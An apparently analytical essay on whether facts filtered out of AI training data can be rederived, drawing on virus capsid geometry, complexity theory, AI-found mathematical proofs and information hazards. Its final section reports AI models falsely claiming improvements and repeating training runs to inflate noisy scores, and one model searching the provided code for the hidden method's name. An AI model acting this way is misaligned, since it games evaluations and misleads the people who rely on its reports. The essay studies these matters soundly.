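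Small viruses have little room for genetic instructions. According to RCSB PDB's *Quasisymmetry in Icosahedral Viruses*, the shell of satellite tobacco necrosis virus is just big enough for a strand of RNA that encodes a single protein, so the shell has to consist of many copies of that protein. Crick and James Watson predicted this kind of construction in the 1950s, before anyone had determined the structure of a virus. Physics Today's *Thermodynamics explains the symmetry of spherical viruses* recounts that they knew little more than that the shells were symmetrical and that individual proteins were not. They concluded from geometry that a shell must have the symmetry of one of the five Platonic solids, such as the cube. Better data later showed that the symmetry is overwhelmingly that of the icosahedron, which has twenty triangular faces.

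According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, a closed shell can hold at most 60 identical units if each connects to its neighbours in exactly the same way. In 1962 Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug worked out how larger shells could use more copies of one protein if the copies can flex a little. The protein forms rings of five at the icosahedral shell's twelve corners and rings of six everywhere else.

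The number of copies follows from a drawing. Take a sheet of paper covered in a honeycomb of hexagons. Start at the centre of one hexagon and move *h* steps in a straight line from centre to centre, then turn by 60 degrees and move *k* more. The straight line from start to finish is one side of a large equilateral triangle, and twenty such triangles fold up into an icosahedron. By the law of cosines, the square of that side, measured in steps, is

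*T* = *h*² + *hk* + *k*².

The area of an equilateral triangle grows with the square of its side. The large triangle therefore has *T* times the area of the smallest triangle on the sheet, which joins the centres of three neighbouring hexagons. Caspar and Klug's scheme places one protein in each corner of every small triangle. The shell has twenty faces, each containing *T* small triangles, so it has 20 × *T* × 3 = 60*T* proteins.

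For *h* = 1 and *k* = 1, *T* is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the shell has 180 proteins, as in tomato bushy stunt virus. For *h* = 2 and *k* = 0, *T* is 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, and the shell has 240. Some values of *T*, such as 2, 6 and 18, are impossible for purely arithmetical reasons. *T* is odd unless *h* and *k* are both even, in which case it is a multiple of four.

Morgan argues that the 60*T* rule is a distinctly biological law, even if spherical viruses exist only by an accident of evolution.

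But the rule has exceptions. *Comparative analysis of the extent of protein–protein interactions in icosahedral viral capsids* (Zimmerman, Rojas Labra and Reddy, 2025) examined 634 shells, some of them engineered, and found 21 with 120 proteins, which would require the forbidden *T* = 2. Polyomaviruses break the rule in another way. Their shells have the *T* = 7 layout of 72 rings. Twelve rings of five proteins and sixty rings of six would make 420 proteins, but all 72 rings in these viruses have five, which makes 360. According to RCSB PDB, long arms on the proteins intertwine with neighbouring proteins and hold the arrangement together.

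The 60*T* rule is therefore false as a claim about every roughly spherical virus. Its defenders could restrict it to icosahedral shells in which copies of one protein fill all the positions in Caspar and Klug's scheme. That removes the exceptions, but only because the number of proteins now follows from the description of the shell. Beatty warned against rescuing a law this way, since a law of nature is supposed to be more than a piece of mathematics. The restricted rule isn't especially biological either. Twarock and Luque (2019), in *Structural puzzles in virology solved with an overarching icosahedral design principle*, point out that the same shapes describe cages of carbon atoms and Buckminster Fuller's geodesic domes. Morgan's example therefore seems to support Beatty's thesis more than it refutes it, unless one agrees with Sober that a mathematical truth can be a biological law.

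Twarock and Luque propose a more ambitious remedy, which treats Caspar and Klug's honeycomb as one of four tilings that can fold into a shell. The other three have triangles or squares between the hexagons. This wider scheme accommodates shells of 120 proteins, as well as the shell of Basilisk, a bacterial virus, whose 1,080 proteins would otherwise need *T* = 18. But it also permits shells based on the regular forms of two tilings that Twarock and Luque have not found in any known virus, perhaps because biologists have studied too few viruses or because such shells would be under too much mechanical stress. Biologists therefore still have to examine viruses to learn which of the possible shells evolution has used.

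### Who has the initial conditions?

Even a complete list of possible shells would leave the sequences of their proteins almost entirely undetermined. A protein is a chain of amino acids. With twenty standard kinds of amino acid, a chain of 200 has 20²⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 261 digits. Knowing that a shell has 180 copies of some protein barely narrows the choice. Aghayeva, writing for Asimov Press, similarly argues that evolution is contingent locally, as with the sequence of a particular protein, but remarkably predictable globally, because physics and chemistry allow a limited number of workable designs.

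How a virus behaves in its host is harder to classify as a matter of law or contingent fact. Given a full description of the virus and the cell, the outcome presumably follows from chemistry. Beatty argues similarly that a gene's effect depends on other genes and on the environment, so an exceptionless statement of that effect would have to spell out the chemical pathway, and would then belong to chemistry. But the description of the virus and the cell would itself be a long list of evolutionary accidents, and a reasoner who knew all of chemistry but none of those accidents could not work out the outcome.

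Beatty's thesis already allows for this. The group that belongs to mathematics, physics and chemistry also includes whatever follows from them "plus initial conditions", and the thesis doesn't limit how detailed those conditions may be. In a deterministic world, a sufficiently detailed account of the early Earth would imply every sequence that ever evolved, so the two groups would overlap. Beatty can appeal to chance to keep them separate. Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, reports that in Beatty's later work two replays of evolution can diverge even if they start out identical. But the initial conditions can also describe a point much later than the early Earth. Offspring inherit most of their parents' traits, so much about an organism can be inferred from a description of a recent ancestor or close relative.

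Hair in mammals is a clear example of a contingent outcome of evolution. Sober notes that biologists explain it by descent from a common ancestor, since it would be extravagant to suppose that hair evolved separately in every species. If someone deleted every statement that a particular species of vole has hair, a reader who knew about other voles would still infer that it does. But Wong lists the platypus among evolution's one-offs, so its relatives would be a poor guide to its bill, which senses electric fields. The premise that contingent facts cannot be rederived is therefore far more plausible for the bill than for the vole's hair, although both facts are equally historical.

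Wong argues that a claim about contingency is incomplete unless it specifies which alternative histories are being compared. For example, animal forms might have been open to chance in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, but heavily constrained later, once early developments had limited what could follow. Similarly, a claim about whether a fact can be derived must specify what information the reasoner starts with. A model trained on filtered data starts with whatever the filter left in, including records of related organisms. We cannot infer from a missing sequence's contingency how much of it these records would restore, but experiments on protein models can measure this.

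## Derivable by whom, and at what cost?

Two reasoners with the same information can end up knowing different things if one has more time, a better method or a faster computer. Anyone who claims that a model could rederive a missing fact has to account for this difference, which the standard logic of knowledge leaves out.

### The knower who has drawn every conclusion

Logicians usually model knowledge with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world that they still consider possible. Suppose Ann knows the axioms of arithmetic. The axioms are then true in all the worlds she considers possible, and so is every theorem, because a theorem holds wherever the axioms do. By the definition, Ann knows every theorem. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, write the rule behind this as

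(*Kφ* and *K*(*φ* → *ψ*)) → *Kψ*,

where *K* means "the agent knows that". A second rule adds that everyone knows all logical truths. Philosophers call the result the problem of logical omniscience, since no real person is like this. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, give the example of somebody who knows that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime.

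One response is to separate actual knowledge from potential knowledge, which is whatever a person could work out from what they know now, given enough concepts and computing power. Only potential knowledge then includes every logical consequence of what the person knows. "Derivable in principle" is much the same idea, and Hawke and colleagues think it overestimates what inference achieves. They imagine Beth, who knows a theorem because a reliable tutor told her. She also believes a second theorem, on the word of a professor who has made a rare mistake. When Beth proves that the two are inconsistent, she sensibly stops believing both, so she loses her knowledge of the first theorem by reasoning. A training corpus contains many such conflicts. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so "everything that follows from the corpus" would include every falsehood. A usable definition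 therefore needs a reasoner who can decide what to trust.

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid omniscience. One lists the statements an agent knows, another requires the agent to be aware of a statement before knowing it, and a third admits "impossible worlds" where logic fails. The fourth, algorithmic knowledge, comes closest to what a filter's designer needs. It counts an agent as knowing a statement if the agent's algorithm returns "yes" for that statement. Computer security analysts, for instance, want to describe an adversary who cannot factor a large number, even though the number determines its factors. For a filter, the algorithm could be a particular model with a particular computing budget. This still doesn't explain why some answers take so much more computation than others.

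In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that an account of knowledge has to include how much computation a derivation takes, or it cannot explain how people learn things "without leaving their armchairs". In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, perhaps by noticing that it equals 40² − 3², but few can name the prime factors of 1,591, even though the two answers have the same content. Aaronson's explanation is that knowing often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time, and people have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring.

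Complexity theorists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows as a polynomial in the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², and slow if it grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. At *n* = 10, *n*² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At *n* = 100, they are 10,000 and about 10³⁰. Aaronson compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

The gap also explains why exact descriptions don't always amount to knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, yet nobody would have called it a known prime. Aaronson attributes this to the lack of a comparably fast method that is sure to find it.

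Aaronson does not think that complexity theory has solved the omniscience problem. Growth rates describe families of questions, but a developer asks about single facts. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps. That number is fixed, so it counts as polynomial, but no computer could carry out that many steps. A single question also belongs to many families. Deciding whether 432,150 is prime is laborious for someone who treats it like any other large number but trivial for someone who notices the final zero. The work needed to derive one fact therefore depends on which shortcuts the reasoner spots, so it is safer to state a limit in actual steps, hours or tokens than to rely on a growth rate.

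### Short programs that nobody can find

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, a quantity from information theory, seems to be a ready-made measure of derivability. It is written *K*(*x*|*y*) and is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that takes *y* as input, outputs *x* and halts. Let *y* be the filtered corpus and *x* a passage that the filter removed. If *K*(*x*|*y*) is small, a short program can produce the passage from the corpus. If it is close to the length of *x* in bits, the corpus doesn't help.

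Consider ten thousand padlocks, each with one of 64,000 possible codes. If the owners chose at random, listing the codes takes about 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits, and almost certainly no program given only the serial numbers can do much better. If the manufacturer computed every code from the serial number by a fixed rule, *K* drops to the length of a program for that rule, perhaps a few thousand bits. (The example uses many locks because the choice of programming language can add or subtract a constant, which would swamp a single 16-bit code.)

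No general procedure can calculate *K*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand, on the complexity it can prove a string to exceed. The system cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than this limit, although nearly all long strings are. So a reviewer could show that a long passage is compressible by producing a short program for it, but could not prove that a passage has no such program.

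*K* also does not measure the work needed to find the program or run it, which is a worse problem for the filter. Suppose the manufacturer encrypts each serial number with a secret 128-bit key and turns the result into a code. One short program, with the key written into it, generates all ten thousand codes from the serial numbers. *K* is again a few thousand bits at most, so by this measure the codes are almost wholly derivable. But somebody without the key might have to try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion keys a second.

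The encryption acts here as a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. By definition, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Nobody has proved that these generators exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Modern cryptography nevertheless relies on functions that appear to be pseudorandom generators.

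Counting only fast programs doesn't help, because the program containing the key is both short and fast, but the person outside the factory has no way to find it.

### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues' solution is to make the observer choose a program before the data arrive. Let *X* be a random source of strings that are *n* bits long, such as batches of lock codes for which the manufacturer picks a new key each time. The observer may use any program *P* that can work out the probability of a string within a time limit *T*. A string to which the program assigns probability *p* then takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to record, so a likely string is cheap and a surprising one is expensive. The best program, *P*\*, is the one that minimises

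|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program and E is the average over the strings that the source produces. The two parts of that minimum have names:

- epiplexity, *S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*\*|
- time-bounded entropy, *H*ₜ(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)]

Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with a fixed amount of computing time can extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. For *n* tosses of a fair coin, the epiplexity is a few bits and the time-bounded entropy is *n* bits. For a source that produces either 010101… or 101010…, both are small.

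The lock codes are now classified correctly. Each batch has a different key, so the observer cannot build the key into the program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time observer, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

They also measured both quantities on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. Each cell's new colour depends only on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

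Under rule 15, every cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. After 48 updates the colour reversals cancel out and the pattern has moved 48 places. The models learned this almost at once. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour is black and the other two cells are white, or if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the others is black. The models made no progress on this rule. They improved slowly on rule 54 as they picked up more structure, so the data had high epiplexity as well as some apparent randomness.

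In all three cases, the first row completely determines the last, and a program of a few lines computes the last row from the first. *K* is therefore nearly the same for all three, although a model can learn everything about one and nothing about another.

The rule 30 result also depends on how the model has to answer. A model that can write out the intermediate rows needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 simple updates. In a separate experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that generated the intermediate rows first. The step-by-step models did worse with little compute, but above a certain amount they suddenly did better, probably because they had found the simple rule and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. A test of whether a filtered model can rederive a fact should therefore let the model reason at length, since a model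 that could work the fact out may fail if it has to answer immediately.

In these terms, a developer following the derivability criterion would keep text with a lot of epiplexity and delete hazardous text that is mostly time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues put randomly generated passwords for software and the inner workings of an algorithm at opposite ends of such a scale. But their measure would be hard to use as a filter. It describes sources of data, usually whole datasets, but a reviewer has to judge single facts. The researchers can estimate it only by training neural networks, and they stress that it counts all structure, whether or not it matters for a given task.

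### Four missing facts

A reasoner may lack a fact for different reasons. Suppose someone has a good scientific library and an ordinary computer, but no almanacs or astronomical records and no access to the padlock.

| Missing fact | What the reasoner lacks | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The thousandth decimal digit of pi | Nothing | A short calculation |
| The two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number | Computation | A faster method, a far more powerful machine, or one of the factors |
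| The date of the next solar eclipse | A measurement | Observations of the sun and moon |
| A randomly chosen padlock code | The fact itself | A record of the code, or the lock |

The digit of pi looks as arbitrary as the padlock code, but it follows from a formula that John Machin published in the eighteenth century:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), where arctan *x* = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − …

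Each new term of the first series is at least 25 times smaller than the one before, which adds about 1.4 correct digits. Roughly 700 terms are enough to reach the thousandth digit, and a computer can calculate them in a moment, so filtering out every table of pi's digits would achieve nothing. A short program can also define the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰, but no computer could finish running it, because with the methods in use the work grows roughly in proportion to the position.

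Suppose a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 decimal digits, is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. The number determines its factors, and a one-line program can find them by trying every possible divisor, so *K* is tiny. But the program might need about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Faster methods exist, though the fastest that Aaronson describes for ordinary computers still takes more than polynomial time. Checking an answer is much easier, because multiplying the two primes by the school method takes only about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. A little information can also replace an enormous amount of computation, since anyone told one factor can find the other with a single division.

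Predicting the eclipse takes very little computation once the reasoner has data, but how far ahead the reasoner can predict depends on how accurate the observations are. Thinking harder about gravity does not reduce errors in them. The moon gains about half a degree an hour on the sun, so an error of a tenth of a degree in the moon's position shifts the predicted time by about 12 minutes. An error of one second in the average length of the lunar month builds up to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, after 1,000 months (about 81 years).

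If the padlock's owner chose the code at random and told nobody, observing anything other than the lock will not reveal it. Someone who has the lock can try codes until it opens. At ten seconds each, trying all 64,000 would take a little over a week. But each attempt is an experiment on the lock, which a reasoner with only text cannot carry out.

Many scientific facts fall between these cases. Someone who doesn't know the boiling point of sulfur could in principle compute it, but heating some sulfur and measuring it is much cheaper. So whether they are missing a computation or a measurement depends on the prices of computing and laboratory work, which change over time.

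### A five-page proof that took decades

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of how quickly the practical limit can move, because nothing is missing from a mathematical problem except the reasoning. The invariant subspace problem is a recent example. When a globe turns about its axis, almost every point moves, but the axis as a whole stays where it is. A line, plane or larger flat space through the origin that a transformation maps into itself is an invariant subspace. With complex numbers and any finite number of dimensions above one, every linear transformation has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space in which lengths and angles still make sense. (More precisely, they asked about bounded operators on a separable complex Hilbert space, and about closed subspaces.)

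*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts attempts to solve the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that the answer is yes for one important class of operators, and in 1973 Victor Lomonosov widened the class considerably. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no for some Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer for Hilbert spaces is yes, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Enflo also argued in a 2023 preprint that the answer is yes.

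The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator on Hilbert space with no invariant subspace of the required kind. An internal research model had found the argument on 14 November. It builds the operator as a limit of simpler ones, each based on a larger finite-dimensional space than the last. The paper came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the Lean proof through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space and not just Banach spaces.

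By Kolmogorov complexity, this proof was always close to what the textbooks contained, because a few pages of text were enough to add it. But that measure doesn't account for how hard those pages were to find. Kurt Gödel raised the difficulty of finding proofs in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. A computer can always decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by checking every string up to that length. For *n* = 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of ones and zeros, too many to check before the stars burn out. Five pages contain far more than 1,000 symbols, so neither the mathematicians nor the model can have searched that way.

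The proof is also short only for readers who know the field. The Lean version runs to 3,753 lines and draws on a large public library of already formalised mathematics. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, on 5 November the model also read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month, which settled an easier question about a more restricted kind of subspace. A reasoner without that paper would have had more to work out.

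A second case from 2026 had an even shorter answer. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is a nonzero constant. In July, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and the model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three dimensions. The post announcing it was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified the result by the next morning. To check such a map, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place.

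A long proof also isn't necessarily hard to find. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced with Claude in November takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), yet it appeared within two weeks of the five-page paper. A better measure of difficulty is how much a reasoner has to write before it succeeds. For a different result in number theory, Anthropic reports that a research version of Claude produced 31 million tokens over two sessions, or about 62,000 pages at 500 tokens per page.

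A developer chooses what to filter before training, but people may use the model for years afterwards, with more computing time and alongside stronger models. If the model lacks a deleted fact only because it hasn't done enough computation to derive it, the deletion may stop working even if the training data stays the same. In 2025 a reviewer could reasonably have classed a counterexample in Hilbert space as something no model would work out.

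### Why better reasoning does not supply measurements

The definitions of Hilbert space and bounded operator, together with the axioms of mathematics, settle the invariant subspace problem, and no experiment could have changed the answer. But Newton's theory doesn't fix the value of the gravitational constant, and would be just as consistent if the constant were one per cent larger.

Finzi and colleagues' framework expresses this difference mathematically. Giving an observer more computing time can lower the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, but never below the Shannon entropy, which is the average uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows how the source works and has unlimited computation. For the ten thousand encrypted lock codes, that minimum is 128 bits, the length of the key. Almost all of their apparent randomness comes from the observer's limited computation, and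 a fast enough computer could in principle remove it. For ten thousand codes that the owners chose at random, the minimum is about 160,000 bits, and more computing power doesn't make the codes any more predictable.

Finzi and colleagues showed both effects in an experiment with rule 30. They took rows of 32 cells, applied the rule four times, and asked a language model to predict the result with the first few cells of the starting row hidden. The computation the model needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were testing every possible way to fill them in. With enough computation, the model's remaining uncertainty fell to one bit per hidden cell, but no lower, because each hidden cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the visible cells were.

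In a real corpus, where facts were not chosen by coin toss, a deleted measurement often leaves traces in other documents, and a better reasoner can infer more from them. Suppose a filter removes the length of the lunar month from every astronomy text but leaves two old chronicles that each record an eclipse. The eclipses are about 1,000 months apart, and each is timed to within an hour. The two timing errors add up to at most two hours, which is about seven seconds per month over the whole interval. A reasoner who can allow for the moon's uneven speed can therefore recover the average month almost to that accuracy from two crude observations. The same reasoner could not do this with only one of the chronicles, because the calculation requires the time between the two eclipses.

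## How much does it help to know that something works?

The two eclipse chronicles help a reasoner because each contains a measurement. A report can also help when it contains no measurements or methods, only the news that somebody has succeeded. Existence information is knowledge that something is possible or has worked, without knowledge of how. For example, someone who reads "A locksmith has opened this model of padlock without the code" learns nothing about the wheels and notches inside, but does learn that the lock has a weakness, and may decide to spend a weekend looking for it.

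### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorts the ways true information can lead to harm, partly by its form. Specific data, such as a blueprint, pose a data hazard. A general idea poses an idea hazard if it creates a risk even without a detailed specification. Drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data poses an attention hazard, even when the information is already public.

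Bostrom mentions existence information under idea hazards, noting that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. Such a demonstration can also be an attention hazard. People who want to do harm could attempt it in countless ways, and finding the most effective one is what Bostrom calls a "vast search task". A demonstration shortens that search. News that something works gives a new idea to experts who doubted it could, while it mainly directs the attention of people who could have found the possibility in a textbook but never thought of it.

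An AI developer who followed the derivability criterion would remove most data hazards and leave most idea hazards in place. That looks unsafe if, as Bostrom worries, someone suitably prepared to develop a weapon may need only the idea, because "the details can be figured out". If so, someone with the general idea and the means to experiment could recover some of the particulars that the criterion treats as impossible to rederive.

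*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a harmful project to a puzzle. A piece is less dangerous when many others are still missing, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most dangerous. Knowing that the project can succeed is therefore an important piece only if that was hard to discover. Its importance also depends on the audience. Publishing an easily discovered fact gives sophisticated adversaries little, because they will probably discover it on their own, but many unsophisticated adversaries may be unable to. A capable model could discover such facts for them.

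Lewis and colleagues give two cases in which information with no technical content led to a biological weapons programme. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a programme.

In another of their cases, researchers announced in 2013 what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, but they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. This severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the claims that existing antitoxins did not work and that the sequence was substantially new. Readers could not have discovered the mistake from the announcement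 alone.

### Deciding whether to try

Knowing that something works can make an attempt seem worth the effort, rule out lines of search, and provide a target to check results against. A piece of news may have one of these effects without the others.

Suppose a project costs 10 and returns 100 if it succeeds. With a 5% chance of success, the expected profit is 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so the project isn't worth starting. It breaks even at 10%. The 5% is the chance that the project is possible at all, multiplied by the chance that this team would succeed if it is. News that somebody else has succeeded raises the first chance to 100% but doesn't change the team's skill or equipment, so the news helps more if the first chance was low.

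| Chance that the project is possible | Chance that this team succeeds if it is | Expected profit before the news | Expected profit after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −5 | 40 |
| 50% | 10% | −5 | 0 |
| 100% | 5% | −5 | −5 |

A capable team that doubted an idea could work should start at once when it learns that it does, but a team that doubted only its own ability learns nothing from the news. The news multiplies a team's chance of success by at most 1/p, where p is the probability the team had given to the project being possible. If the team had already put p at 80%, its chance rises by a factor of at most 1.25.

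### Narrowing the search

Suppose there are 1,024 equally promising approaches to a problem and exactly one works. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. If a news report shows that the successful approach belongs to a class of 32, it supplies log₂(1,024/32) = 5 of those bits. Someone who tries the approaches one by one then needs about 16 attempts on average instead of about 512. In general, narrowing *N* approaches to *M* supplies log₂(*N*/*M*) bits.

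The five bits come from details in the report, such as who succeeded, how long they took or what equipment they had, and not from the bare fact that somebody succeeded. If three students opened the padlock in an afternoon with their bare hands, the reader can rule out every approach that requires a workshop.

In mathematics, a one-word answer can end a line of work. Someone who thought the two possible answers to the invariant subspace problem equally likely would have gained exactly one bit of information from the word "no". They would also have known to stop trying to prove that every operator has an invariant subspace and start looking for a counterexample, which might have saved years.

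Learning many bits can also save no useful time. Someone who learns 28 bits of a secret 128-bit key still has 2¹⁰⁰ keys to try, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion keys a second. And when the missing fact is an arbitrary string, such as the combination to a padlock, learning that it exists usually supplies no bits, because nobody doubted that it did.

### Checking attempts against a target

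Knowing how well somebody else's method worked helps a researcher recognise success. Suppose 2% of a researcher's ideas for training a model would raise its test score by 10 points and the rest would do nothing. Scores vary by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so a worthless idea will score above the baseline half the time.

A researcher who accepts the first idea that beats the baseline will usually accept a worthless one. The chance that the accepted idea is genuine is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5), or about 4%. A researcher who has read that somebody gained 10 points can instead require a gain of at least 6. Only about one worthless idea in 740 reaches 6 points by luck, while about 98% of genuine ones do, so the chance that an accepted idea is genuine rises to about 94%.

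Holding out for such a result takes many attempts. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance for each. (People who test language models call this pass@k, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* explains.) With *p* = 2% and *k* = 100, this chance is about 87%. A careful researcher who hadn't read any news could also hold out for such a result, but would not know whether any idea could produce it, and might give up or settle for a weaker one after fifty failures.

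AI agents that try to improve themselves have trouble with noisy scores. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) studied seven methods in which agents propose changes to their own prompts, skills or memories and keep those that score higher. The agents proposed some helpful changes, but the selection step was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, likewise notes that agents' recent successes in AI research have come on tasks where success is easy to verify.

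A published result does not always solve this problem. A researcher who knows only that a method works has no number to aim for, and even a known gain is little help if it is small compared with the noise. In the example above, a researcher who knew that the true gain was 1 point would still find it hard to tell a real improvement from a lucky result.

### Was the atomic bomb's main secret that it was possible?

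People often use the atomic bomb to illustrate the power of existence information. According to an essay in the University of Chicago Magazine, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki "the great secret was out. The bomb works." The historian Steven Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, agrees that the "biggest secret" revealed at Hiroshima was that such a weapon was possible and that the United States had made one. Many scientists on both sides had thought that building a fission weapon was impossible or would cost too much in wartime, and the explosion showed everyone that it could be done.

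The physicist Hans Bethe made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in a radio discussion printed by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950). He had opposed public debate before the American decision to build the weapon, because it gave the Russians "the information that we consider it feasible" and that the Americans were making it. He thought this more or less forced the Russians to build one too. His argument is partly about how much the project was worth to them, since a weapon is worth more to a country whose rival is building one.

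But the Americans did not yet know that the hydrogen bomb would work. Bethe said in the same discussion that nobody could predict whether they would be able to make it. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, they had no workable proposal until 1951 and did not confirm it in a test until 1952. So in early 1950 the Russians could learn only what American experts believed. That might reasonably have made them more confident of success, but not certain.

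Wellerstein objects to the broader idea that a secret separated countries with an atomic bomb from countries without one, as scientists had before him. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They held that the weapons rested on facts of nature that scientists in any country could discover, given the proper resources. This is close to the derivability criterion's premise about general science, but it depends heavily on the condition about resources. According to Time's *Science*, the physicists Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected almost any industrial nation to be able to start producing bombs within about five years.

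Politicians also stressed the resources. Shapin reports that in September 1945 President Truman told the secretary of state that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Two months later Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should protect their production methods, which they had developed at enormous expense and on a gigantic scale.

Wellerstein's best evidence comes from 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland published an account of the basic idea behind the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no extensive scientific training and had spent two years piecing the idea together from public sources and conversations. No new country developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. A country still needed materials, practical know-how, trained scientists, experience with fission weapons and a large nuclear industry. Countries may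 have had other reasons not to build one, but this history suggests that most were held back by a lack of capacity, like the team in the last row of the table. Morland's article also contained far more than existence information, so if it made little difference, the news alone that a hydrogen bomb worked would probably have made less.

The Soviet Union is harder to use as evidence for either side, because nobody can tell how much knowing that a bomb was possible helped it build one. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, only four years after Hiroshima. But Stalin had probably learned of the American project before Hiroshima from the spy Klaus Fuchs, who also supplied a lot of design information. Days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official history of the project, which Soviet scientists read avidly in translation.

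### Hiding a training method from a model

Researchers can ask a language model to find a result it has never seen, whereas historians can't rerun 1945 with the news withheld. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The hidden result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Many existing techniques give a model only a single score for each attempt at a problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the paper that introduced it, SDPO also uses text that explains why an attempt failed, such as a program's error message, and turns it into a more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

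Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for the extra training time it needed, or 35% on a more generous assessment. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their scores look better.

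Two newer models did better. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and it searched the provided code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. A researcher confident that the method worked would have had more reason to suspect a mistake in their own code.

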